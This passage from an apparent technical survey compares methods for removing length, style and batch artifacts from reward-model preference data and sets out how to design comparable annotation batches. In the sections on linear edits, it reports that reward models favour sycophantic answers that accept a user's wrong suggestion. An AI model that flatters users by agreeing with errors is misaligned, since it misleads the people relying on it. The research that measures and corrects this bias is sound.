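*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) adapts the idea of training a network to discard information about the scanner. The method, DIAL, uses labelled pairs from one source and unlabelled answers from a second, the target. The language model has two output layers. One learns scores from the labelled pairs in the usual way. The other, the critic, learns to give different values to answers from the two sources. Training then adjusts the language model's embeddings to shrink that difference until the critic can no longer separate the sources.

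The method rests on a bound for the error $\epsilon_T$ on the target:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ is the error on the labelled source, $W_1$ is the distance between the two sets of answers, and $K$ limits how fast the score can change between similar answers. Training reduces both terms, but the bound assumes that the same true preferences apply to both sources.

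Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with Gemma-2B, a small language model. When they trained on English Reddit pairs and tested on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as training on labelled translations. When they trained on answers rewritten in formal language and tested on the original posts, it raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3%. With ten labelled examples from a safety dataset, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%.

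Another test of DIAL used a task with a deliberate shortcut. Each question lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the right answer is the odd one out. If the four are always fruits in the training data, a reward model can succeed by rejecting fruit. On questions about other categories, ordinary reward models often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. DIAL did much better, although the questions it had from the new category were unlabeled.

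Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a case in which this would fail. Suppose the training questions have four fruits and a vegetable, and the target questions have four vegetables and a fruit. The model could make the embeddings of fruit and vegetables alike across the two sources but still learn only to reject fruit. A similar problem arises when two batches have opposite preferences but their answers look the same. The critic doesn't use the labels, so it can't tell the batches apart. DIAL is therefore suited to batches that look different but reflect the same preferences.

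None of these tests involved annotators or interfaces. The test that came closest to studying a real collection variable used a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. As training proceeds, these answers drift away from the ones people labelled, much as answers change when a new model replaces an old one. Wu and Choudhury adapted the reward model to the chatbot's latest answers after each round, and the chatbot learned more quickly which requests to comply with and which to refuse.

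Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, target a list of features rather than a batch. Their method is called PRISM but has no connection with the PRISM dataset. It treats changes such as lengthening an answer or altering its tone as operations that should leave the score unchanged. In practice, software measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates traits such as sycophancy. For one pair, the loss is

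$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \lambda_1 k\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

The number $k$ is a kernel, a measure of similarity close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when they don't. Subtracting it raises the margin required on pairs where length or tone can't explain the preference. The second term, computed over a group of answers, penalises any correlation between the score and a feature $\Phi_j$. Both penalties are small, with strengths of at most 0.1. At a margin of 0, the first raises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin from 0.5 to at most 0.525.

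The resulting reward model scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary reward model from the group that had assembled the training data. On RM-Bench, it scored 71.0, and the best competitor in the comparison scored 70.1. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, it scored only 46.9%, worse than guessing, so style still influenced it.

Its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, which Ye and colleagues present as a success. But if better answers really are somewhat longer, a correlation of zero is an over-correction. GPT-4o also rated helpfulness, and penalising a correlation between score and helpfulness would work against the reward model's purpose.

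### Adding pairs with a known answer

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to weaken artifacts without listing them. The researchers form new pairs from the answers in each preference pair and answers to other prompts. They label an answer written for the prompt as better than one written for a different prompt, and they label two answers from other prompts as a tie.

Each original pair yields eight added comparisons with a winner and six ties. In the earlier example, the phrase "I hope this helps" appeared in 30% of winning answers and 10% of losing ones. In the eight added comparisons, it appears in 20% of both winners and losers, so the overall gap falls from 20 points to about 2. A reward model could still fit the added wins by relevance and reward the phrase only when both answers are relevant. The ties discourage this because their loss is lowest when two equally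 irrelevant answers get the same score, whether or not either contains the phrase.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues applied this method to 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. Of the added pairs, they kept only those that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on the harder chat questions rose by 14 points, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

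A chatbot trained with the new reward model beat GPT-4 in 52.5% of comparisons after adjusting for length, up from 33.5%, and wrote shorter answers. Leaving out the ties lowered this figure only to 51.7%. ODIN, a method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3%. Much of the gain therefore probably came from reducing the preference for long answers.

The researchers also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers. In best-of-N selection, the new reward model picked answers with this phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did. Shuffling answers across eight datasets should also weaken a preference for the style of one dataset, but the experiments did not measure that. Shuffling should have less effect on a preference that depends on the prompt, such as one for short answers about programming and long answers about cooking,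 because none of the added pairs contains two relevant answers.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues use more targeted ties, in which two answers are equally good but differ in a feature that shouldn't matter. They prove that more pairs from the same source can't remove an artifact, whereas ties add evidence that the feature makes no difference.

In batch B of the length example, adding one tie per original pair, with each tie counted as half a win, lowers the longer answer's share of wins from 70% to 60% and its weight from 0.85 to 0.41. Adding three ties per original pair lowers the weight to 0.20. Ties therefore shrink the artifact gradually, but they also shrink a genuine preference if someone wrongly labels the answers equal. In the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this work, one of the researchers agrees that ties can't correct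 errors in the best available judgment of whether two answers are equal.

### Choosing which ties to add

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, reduce the number of ties needed. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs and then calculate its margin on each candidate tie. A tie with a margin of 0 teaches nothing, because the model already treats the answers as equal. The strength of the push from a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to

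$$\tanh(m/2)$$

so a tie with a margin of 2 pushes more than seven times as hard as one with a margin of 0.2. The simplest version of the method keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction. A more expensive version also estimates how the whole model would respond to each tie.

The researchers tested both on Llama-3.2-1B, trained by direct preference optimization. In one task, the model recommends one of two hotels. The better hotel depends mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, also correlate with better hotels in the training data. The test data reverse that correlation. The model was right 92.1% of the time with 500 ties chosen by margin, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer answer usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. There, the model was right 68.4% of the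 time with ties chosen by margin and 59.3% with random ties.

The researchers planted these artifacts, so they knew exactly which details to vary. They leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural preference data and how many to add. A developer who suspects that a batch's interface biased its labels against long answers would need pairs of long and short answers known to be equally good, and couldn't use that batch's labels to identify them.

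### Giving suspicious pairs less weight

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps every pair but changes its influence. Before training, fixed rules produce versions of each chosen answer with less formatting, wordiness or stock phrasing. During training, the method measures how much the margin changes when such a version replaces the chosen answer. It also adds a penalty if the rejected answer would now win. The weight of the pair is

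$$\max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where $s$ is the average change plus any penalty. If removing the formatting lowers the margin from 1.2 to 0.7, the pair counts half as much.

The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer3. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 72.2% to 74.2% for one with 8 billion. On the hard part of RM-Bench, it rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. The larger model gained only 0.1 points on RewardBench 2.

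When the weights were calculated once, before training, the smaller model scored only 66.4% on RM-Bench, lower than with no correction. The researchers suggest that a reward model can't be used to identify the pairs that teach shortcuts until it has learned some of those shortcuts. This result is a reason not to filter preference data in advance with an untrained model.

DynaCF changes only the chosen answers, and its rules may remove useful content. It also reduces the weight of pairs in which people had good reason to prefer a list. If every pair in a batch has the same artifact, reducing all their weights leaves less data but doesn't reveal what people would have chosen without the artifact.

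### Editing a trained reward model

Developers who reuse a public reward model may not be able to retrain it. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes only the last layer. It first learns which patterns in the embeddings correspond to listed attributes, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, partly from answers rewritten to have more or less of each. For an attribute with direction $C$, it changes the weights to

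$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the score no longer changes along that direction, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it changes half as much. The method uses the strength that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than a set amount. For each new dataset, it then needs only unlabelled answers to select the attributes that influence the scores most.

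The table shows average accuracy for five reward models. Arena-StyleConflict contains pairs from LMArena in which style conflicts with the human choice, and JudgeBiasBench tests for a range of biases.

| Benchmark | Original | Further training with RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

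The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, where accuracy rose only to chance. The edits had evidently removed much of the reward model's misleading preference for style, but they could not enable it to identify the better answer. Chatbots trained with an edited reward model wrote shorter answers than those trained with the original, and another language model rated the shorter answers about as good or better.

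In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found limits to such edits. They calculated the average embeddings of wordy and concise answers, for example, and removed the direction between the two averages. This reduced biases based on length, confident wording and an option's position in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points.

To test for sycophancy, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Chatbots trained with BiasReducer's edits were rated less sycophantic, but the overall rating doesn't show whether they still agreed with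 users who were right.

Fein and colleagues also consider a reward model's sensitivity to model style hard to remove with linear edits. They measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model, compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward model's scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Of the biases they studied, this is the closest to a collection artifact, because different models write the answers in different batches. It is hard to separate from the content of the answers, so removing it would probably remove some information about quality too.

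### Removing a real preference

Developers have probably already over-corrected for length. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, using concise correct answers, wordy correct answers and incorrect answers. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that preference, chose incorrect answers more often when the correct one was wordy. Developers who correct for annotators or dates with equal confidence could do similar harm, which would be harder to notice because there are no known correct answers to check against.

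Making whole batches agree could remove a difference that the developer wanted. In HH-RLHF, for example, making the helpfulness and harmlessness parts agree would weaken the preference for refusing dangerous requests. BiasReducer's way of selecting attributes wouldn't prevent this mistake, because a real preference can influence scores as strongly as an artifact. Its check on ordinary pairs is also limited, because an artifact in those pairs makes the uncorrected model look more accurate.

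Complete confounding remains a problem for every method, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues prove for an artifact that rises and falls exactly with quality. The corrections in this section get around it by adding an assumption. RRM assumes that a relevant answer always beats an irrelevant one, while the other methods assume that certain answers are equally good or that certain features shouldn't matter. When the assumption is right, the correction can work even though the labels alone can't show what to correct. Movva and colleagues likewise supplied the judgment that unsafe answers should lose when they flipped 1,000 LMArena labels. Without a defensible assumption, a developer needs new labels, such as anchor pairs.

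| Correction | Tested on real collection variables? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ComBat | No; the algebra is enough to reject it | Avoid: it cancels out or changes the preference itself |
| Batch labels, separate layers, annotator effects | Yes, on annotators and labelling standards | The best starting point, if the developer can justify whose preferences to use |
| DIAL | Partly, on answers from a changing chatbot; otherwise on language, writing style and task | Promising when batches look different but people want the same things |
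| The method of Ye and colleagues | No; length, vocabulary, tone and similar traits | Modest gains; only for features that clearly shouldn't matter |
| RRM and ties | No; length, planted phrases and planted details | Good for a known surface artifact; ties are only as good as the judgment behind them |
| DynaCF | No; formatting, wordiness and stock phrases | Useful for style, but can't recover missing preferences |
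| BiasReducer and other linear edits | No; length, confidence, sycophancy and similar traits | A cheap repair for simple biases; unreliable for sycophancy and model style |

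## How should preference data be collected so that batches can be compared?

Corrections made after collection rely on assumptions that no one can check from the labels. A developer who plans ahead can collect the missing information by varying the possible causes of a difference between batches separately. If those causes are completely confounded, no method can separate them afterwards.

Not every batch has to contain every type of item. *Flexible experimental designs for valid single-cell RNA-sequencing experiments allowing batch effects correction* (Song, Chan and Wei, 2020) proves this for data on individual cells. Under mild conditions, its model can separate batch effects from biology if one batch contains every cell type and each of the others contains at least two. It can also do so if the batches form a chain, with each sharing two cell types with the next.

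The proof assumes that the difference between two cell types is the same in every batch, and batch-specific preferences violate that assumption. Two batches that both compare long answers with short ones can show whether people judged length the same way, but not whether they judged refusals or jargon the same way. The batches therefore have to overlap on every feature the developer cares about.

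### Assigning the work at random

*Experimental design for single-cell RNA sequencing* lists three principles that the statistician R. A. Fisher set out in 1935: replication, randomisation and blocking. Blocking, often the hardest to follow, means spreading the conditions of interest evenly across batches. In preference data, every annotator pool should get the same mix of prompts and answer-writing models on every version of the interface.

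Software should randomly assign interface versions to individual annotators within each vendor. If one vendor's staff all use the old interface and another's all use the new one, the effects of vendor and interface are confounded. People at one vendor also share working conditions, so their labels may resemble one another. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators.

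Random assignment doesn't remove an interface's effect. In the earlier scroll bar example, both screens would now show programming and cooking prompts, and the pooled reward model would still learn the same compromise weight for length. But a prompt's subject would no longer predict its screen, so the model couldn't learn to prefer short answers about programming and long ones about cooking. The developer could also attribute the difference in labels between the screens to the screens themselves.

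If annotators write their own prompts, the prompts vary with the annotator pool. Each pool can also judge some prompts from a shared set, like the prewritten prompts in Community Alignment.

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) summarises similar designs from educational testing for comparing two versions of an exam. Examiners can randomly split one population and give each half a different version, or give everyone both versions, with half the people taking them in the opposite order. If examiners can't assign the groups at random, they can give both groups a shared set of anchor questions. A developer can randomise screens within a pool, but needs anchors to compare pools in different countries or years.

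### Overlapping the old and the new

Chatbots and instructions change during a project, so developers can't randomise everything from the start. They can, however, keep the old conditions running for a while. In the earlier example, one week brought both a new chatbot and revised instructions. Suppose the developer divides that week's 2,000 pairs like this:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
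|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot's answers | 900 | 100 |
| New chatbot's answers | 100 | 900 |

The effective sample size here is 180, using the formula from genomics. If the outcome is how often the longer answer wins, the standard error for the effect of the instructions is about 3.7 percentage points. It would fall to 2.2 points with an even split of 500 pairs per cell, and rise to 11 points with only 10 pairs in each of the small cells. With no pairs in those cells, the effect could not be estimated. Moving a tenth of the work therefore provides most of the benefit. The fourth cell also shows whether the new instructions affect the two chatbots' answers differently.

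If each batch overlaps only with the one before it, errors build up from one batch to the next. With ten batches, a comparison of the first and last has three times the standard error of a comparison between adjacent batches, assuming independent errors. Including the same set of pairs in every batch avoids this.

### Answer order and repeated items

Developers should randomise which answer appears first and record the order. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time when the order was random, showing no overall position bias. The three language models that judged the same data all favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Randomising the order is therefore at least as important for batches labelled by AI as for those labelled by people.

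Repeated items measure how stable one person's choices are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first called that answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so guessing would score below 50%. The sample is small, but it suggests that slight preferences are unstable even over a few days.

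Collecting several judgments per pair also helps. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preferences for text and audio, reports that three to four raters are needed for moderately reliable ratings of individual items, and that good reliability costs about nine times as much as a single rating. Comparing whole batches is easier because the errors on individual pairs partly average out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of answers with advertising, had people judge the same pairs with and without a label. Overall preferences in random halves of the data agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. However, both halves came from the same collection, so their agreement can't rule out a shared bias.

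### Anchor pairs

An anchor pair is a preference pair that annotators label in every batch. It serves the same purpose as reference cells in the Quartet project and travelling subjects in brain imaging.

Good anchor pairs divide opinion fairly evenly. If 99% of people prefer one answer, even a strong interface effect will barely change the result. The two answers in each pair should also differ in features the developer suspects, such as length or formatting, and in some pairs they should differ in only one of these. Which answer is better shouldn't depend on the date, as it does for the question about South Africa's president.

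In *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints*, Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker found that the questions shared between exams may not need to match the whole exam's content and difficulty exactly if the exam measures a single ability. Preference data measures many things at once, so this exception probably doesn't apply. For example, anchors about length can't replace anchors about refusals. Their suggestion to use every question two exams share, rather than just a small block, should carry over better to preference data.

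Annotators must not recognise the anchors. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that workers can collectively identify test questions and then pay more attention to them. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), small pools are a particular problem because the questions recur and workers flag them. A developer therefore needs a large pool of anchors in the same format as ordinary pairs, and should normally show each annotator a given anchor only once. Replacing a few anchors in each batch limits how often they recur, and the remaining anchors still link the batches.

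Old answers reused as anchors may stand out once newer chatbots write better ones. The surrounding items can also influence judgments. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) labelled uses of a phrase as annoying or legitimate in batches on different days. They kept some older texts in the second batch because people apply a category more or less readily depending on how common it is. A developer could address both problems by giving some annotators in each batch a session containing only anchors, so that the anchors are always judged alongside the same items.

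### Where the parallel with reference samples fails

Earlier measurements don't affect a laboratory's reference sample, and anchors (fixed items that are scored repeatedly) work almost the same way when AI models do the judging. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a system in which an AI judge regularly scores a fixed set of items with frozen human labels. The items never change, so a shift in the scores must come from the judge.

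When the same people judge the anchors, the answers repeated in every batch, their choices can shift because they remember earlier ones, gain experience or change their minds. Using new people for each batch avoids the memory problem, but a shift on the anchors could then reflect a real difference in preferences between the groups. Anchors also can't show which batch is right, so a developer shouldn't simply subtract the difference between batches, although geneticists can make a similar correction by dividing by a reference sample.

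One way to separate the effect of a new screen from changes over time is to have the same people use both screens, with half starting on the old one and half on the new one. Let $c$ be the new screen's effect on how often the longer answer wins, and $t$ the change in that share over time. Between sessions, the share changes by $t + c$ for people who start on the old screen and by $t - c$ for the others. Half the difference between these changes is $c$, and half their sum is $t$. The two sessions need different but comparable anchors so that people can't repeat choices they remember. The calculation fails if habits learned on one screen persist on the other.

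### How many anchor labels?

Suppose the longer answer wins 55% of anchor comparisons in one batch, and the developer wants to notice if it wins 65% in another. The usual formula for the number of labels per batch is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With $p_1 = 0.55$ and $p_2 = 0.65$, it gives about 373 labels per batch.

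That assumes the labels are independent, but someone who likes long answers will tend to choose them repeatedly. If each annotator labels $m$ anchors and the correlation between one person's labels is $\rho$, the developer has to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 labels per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95.

| Shift to detect | Independent labels | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 |
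|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 60% | 1,531 | 2,985 | 4,439 |
| 55% to 65% | 373 | 727 | 1,081 |
| 55% to 75% | 85 | 166 | 248 |

The last two columns assume 20 labels per annotator, so 727 labels take about 37 people. Collecting more labels from each person reduces that number, but at a correlation of 0.05 a developer needs at least 19 people per batch, however many anchors each one labels. The true correlation between labels from the same person is uncertain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured a related quantity, the correlation between annotators who share working conditions. A pilot with a few dozen people would give a rough estimate of the correlation between one person's labels.

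Developers should also spread the labels over many pairs. They learn more about length in general from about seven labels on each of 100 pairs than from 73 labels on each of ten, because the effect of a screen may vary from pair to pair.

### What golden questions catch and miss

Many developers already insert golden questions, which have a known answer, to find careless annotators. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend golden questions that have a clear answer and look like ordinary pairs. They use a reward model to select the pairs it is most certain about and suggest that experts then filter them.

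In one test, 90 people on Prolific each judged nine pairs of responses for safety. Two of the nine were golden questions, and participants who answered both correctly earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the participants got ordinary-looking golden questions, and the other half got the same pairs with an instruction such as "Please select Response 2".

| Type of golden question | Accuracy on other pairs, if both correct | If at least one wrong |
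|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both types identified less accurate annotators. The ordinary-looking questions separated the groups by 11.1 points and the instructions by 7.0, but with only 45 people per type and seven other pairs per person, the difference between the two types could easily be due to chance.

Paying for accuracy also changes how annotators behave. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a fixed bonus for passing a test with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Under a fixed bonus, annotators can do just enough to pass. As the company checks more labels, its loss from not observing effort directly shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with the fixed bonus and $1/n$ with rising pay, where $n$ is the number of labels checked. If these rates already hold for small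 samples, checking 100 labels instead of 25 would cut the loss by a factor of 2.4 with the fixed bonus and 4 with rising pay.

The same researchers argue that comparing annotators' labels with an expert's is a poor check on preference data, because careful people may legitimately disagree. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, a careful annotator agrees with a careful expert only slightly more often than someone guessing would. They propose checking annotators' consistency instead, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies persist even among people who pass attention checks.

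Neither golden questions nor consistency checks would reveal a habit that a whole pool shares. The golden questions in the Prolific test had an estimated probability above 99.99%, which corresponds to a margin of about 9.2. If everyone in a batch gave an extra 0.85 points to the longer answer, as in batch B of the length example, a shorter golden answer would still win 99.98% of the time, so everyone would pass. On an evenly matched pair, the same habit would make the longer answer win 70% of the time. Golden questions therefore make poor anchors. If a reward model is used to choose them, bonuses could also teach annotators to share that model's biases.

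### What it costs and what to record

Participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study earned $14 an hour for a half-hour task with about 15 pairs, or roughly 47 cents per label. At that rate, 727 anchor labels would cost about $340 per batch before fees. At the same pace but Community Alignment's pay of $28 to $90 an hour, they would cost about $680 to $2,200. The anchors add 7% more labels to a batch of 10,000 but 73% more to a batch of 1,000, so a developer with small weekly batches may have to combine several weeks or settle for detecting larger shifts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that full checks are expensive and argue that even a small set of repeated items helps, but how small the set can be is still an open question.

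Recording the conditions costs much less, and without these records the other measures are of little use.

| Record for every label | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Annotator code and vendor | Separating individual habits from those of a pool |
| Version of the interface and instructions | Measuring the effect of a change |
| Models that wrote the answers, with sampling settings | Separating new answers from new standards |
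| Date, time and time spent | Finding drift, long sessions and missed breaks |
| Order of the answers on the screen | Estimating position bias |
| Source of the prompt | Comparing pools on the same kind of prompt |
| Whether the pair is an anchor, repeat or golden question | Analysing each kind separately |

Public datasets record only some of this. PRISM and Community Alignment link labels to individual annotators, for example, but HH-RLHF doesn't. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used datasets lack the repeated items, reworded items or timing information they need for their checks.

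D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, examined OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and judged current RLHF practice by the standards of survey research. They found that it does not adequately define the population or what the labels are supposed to measure, and that companies disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whose preferences their systems reflect.
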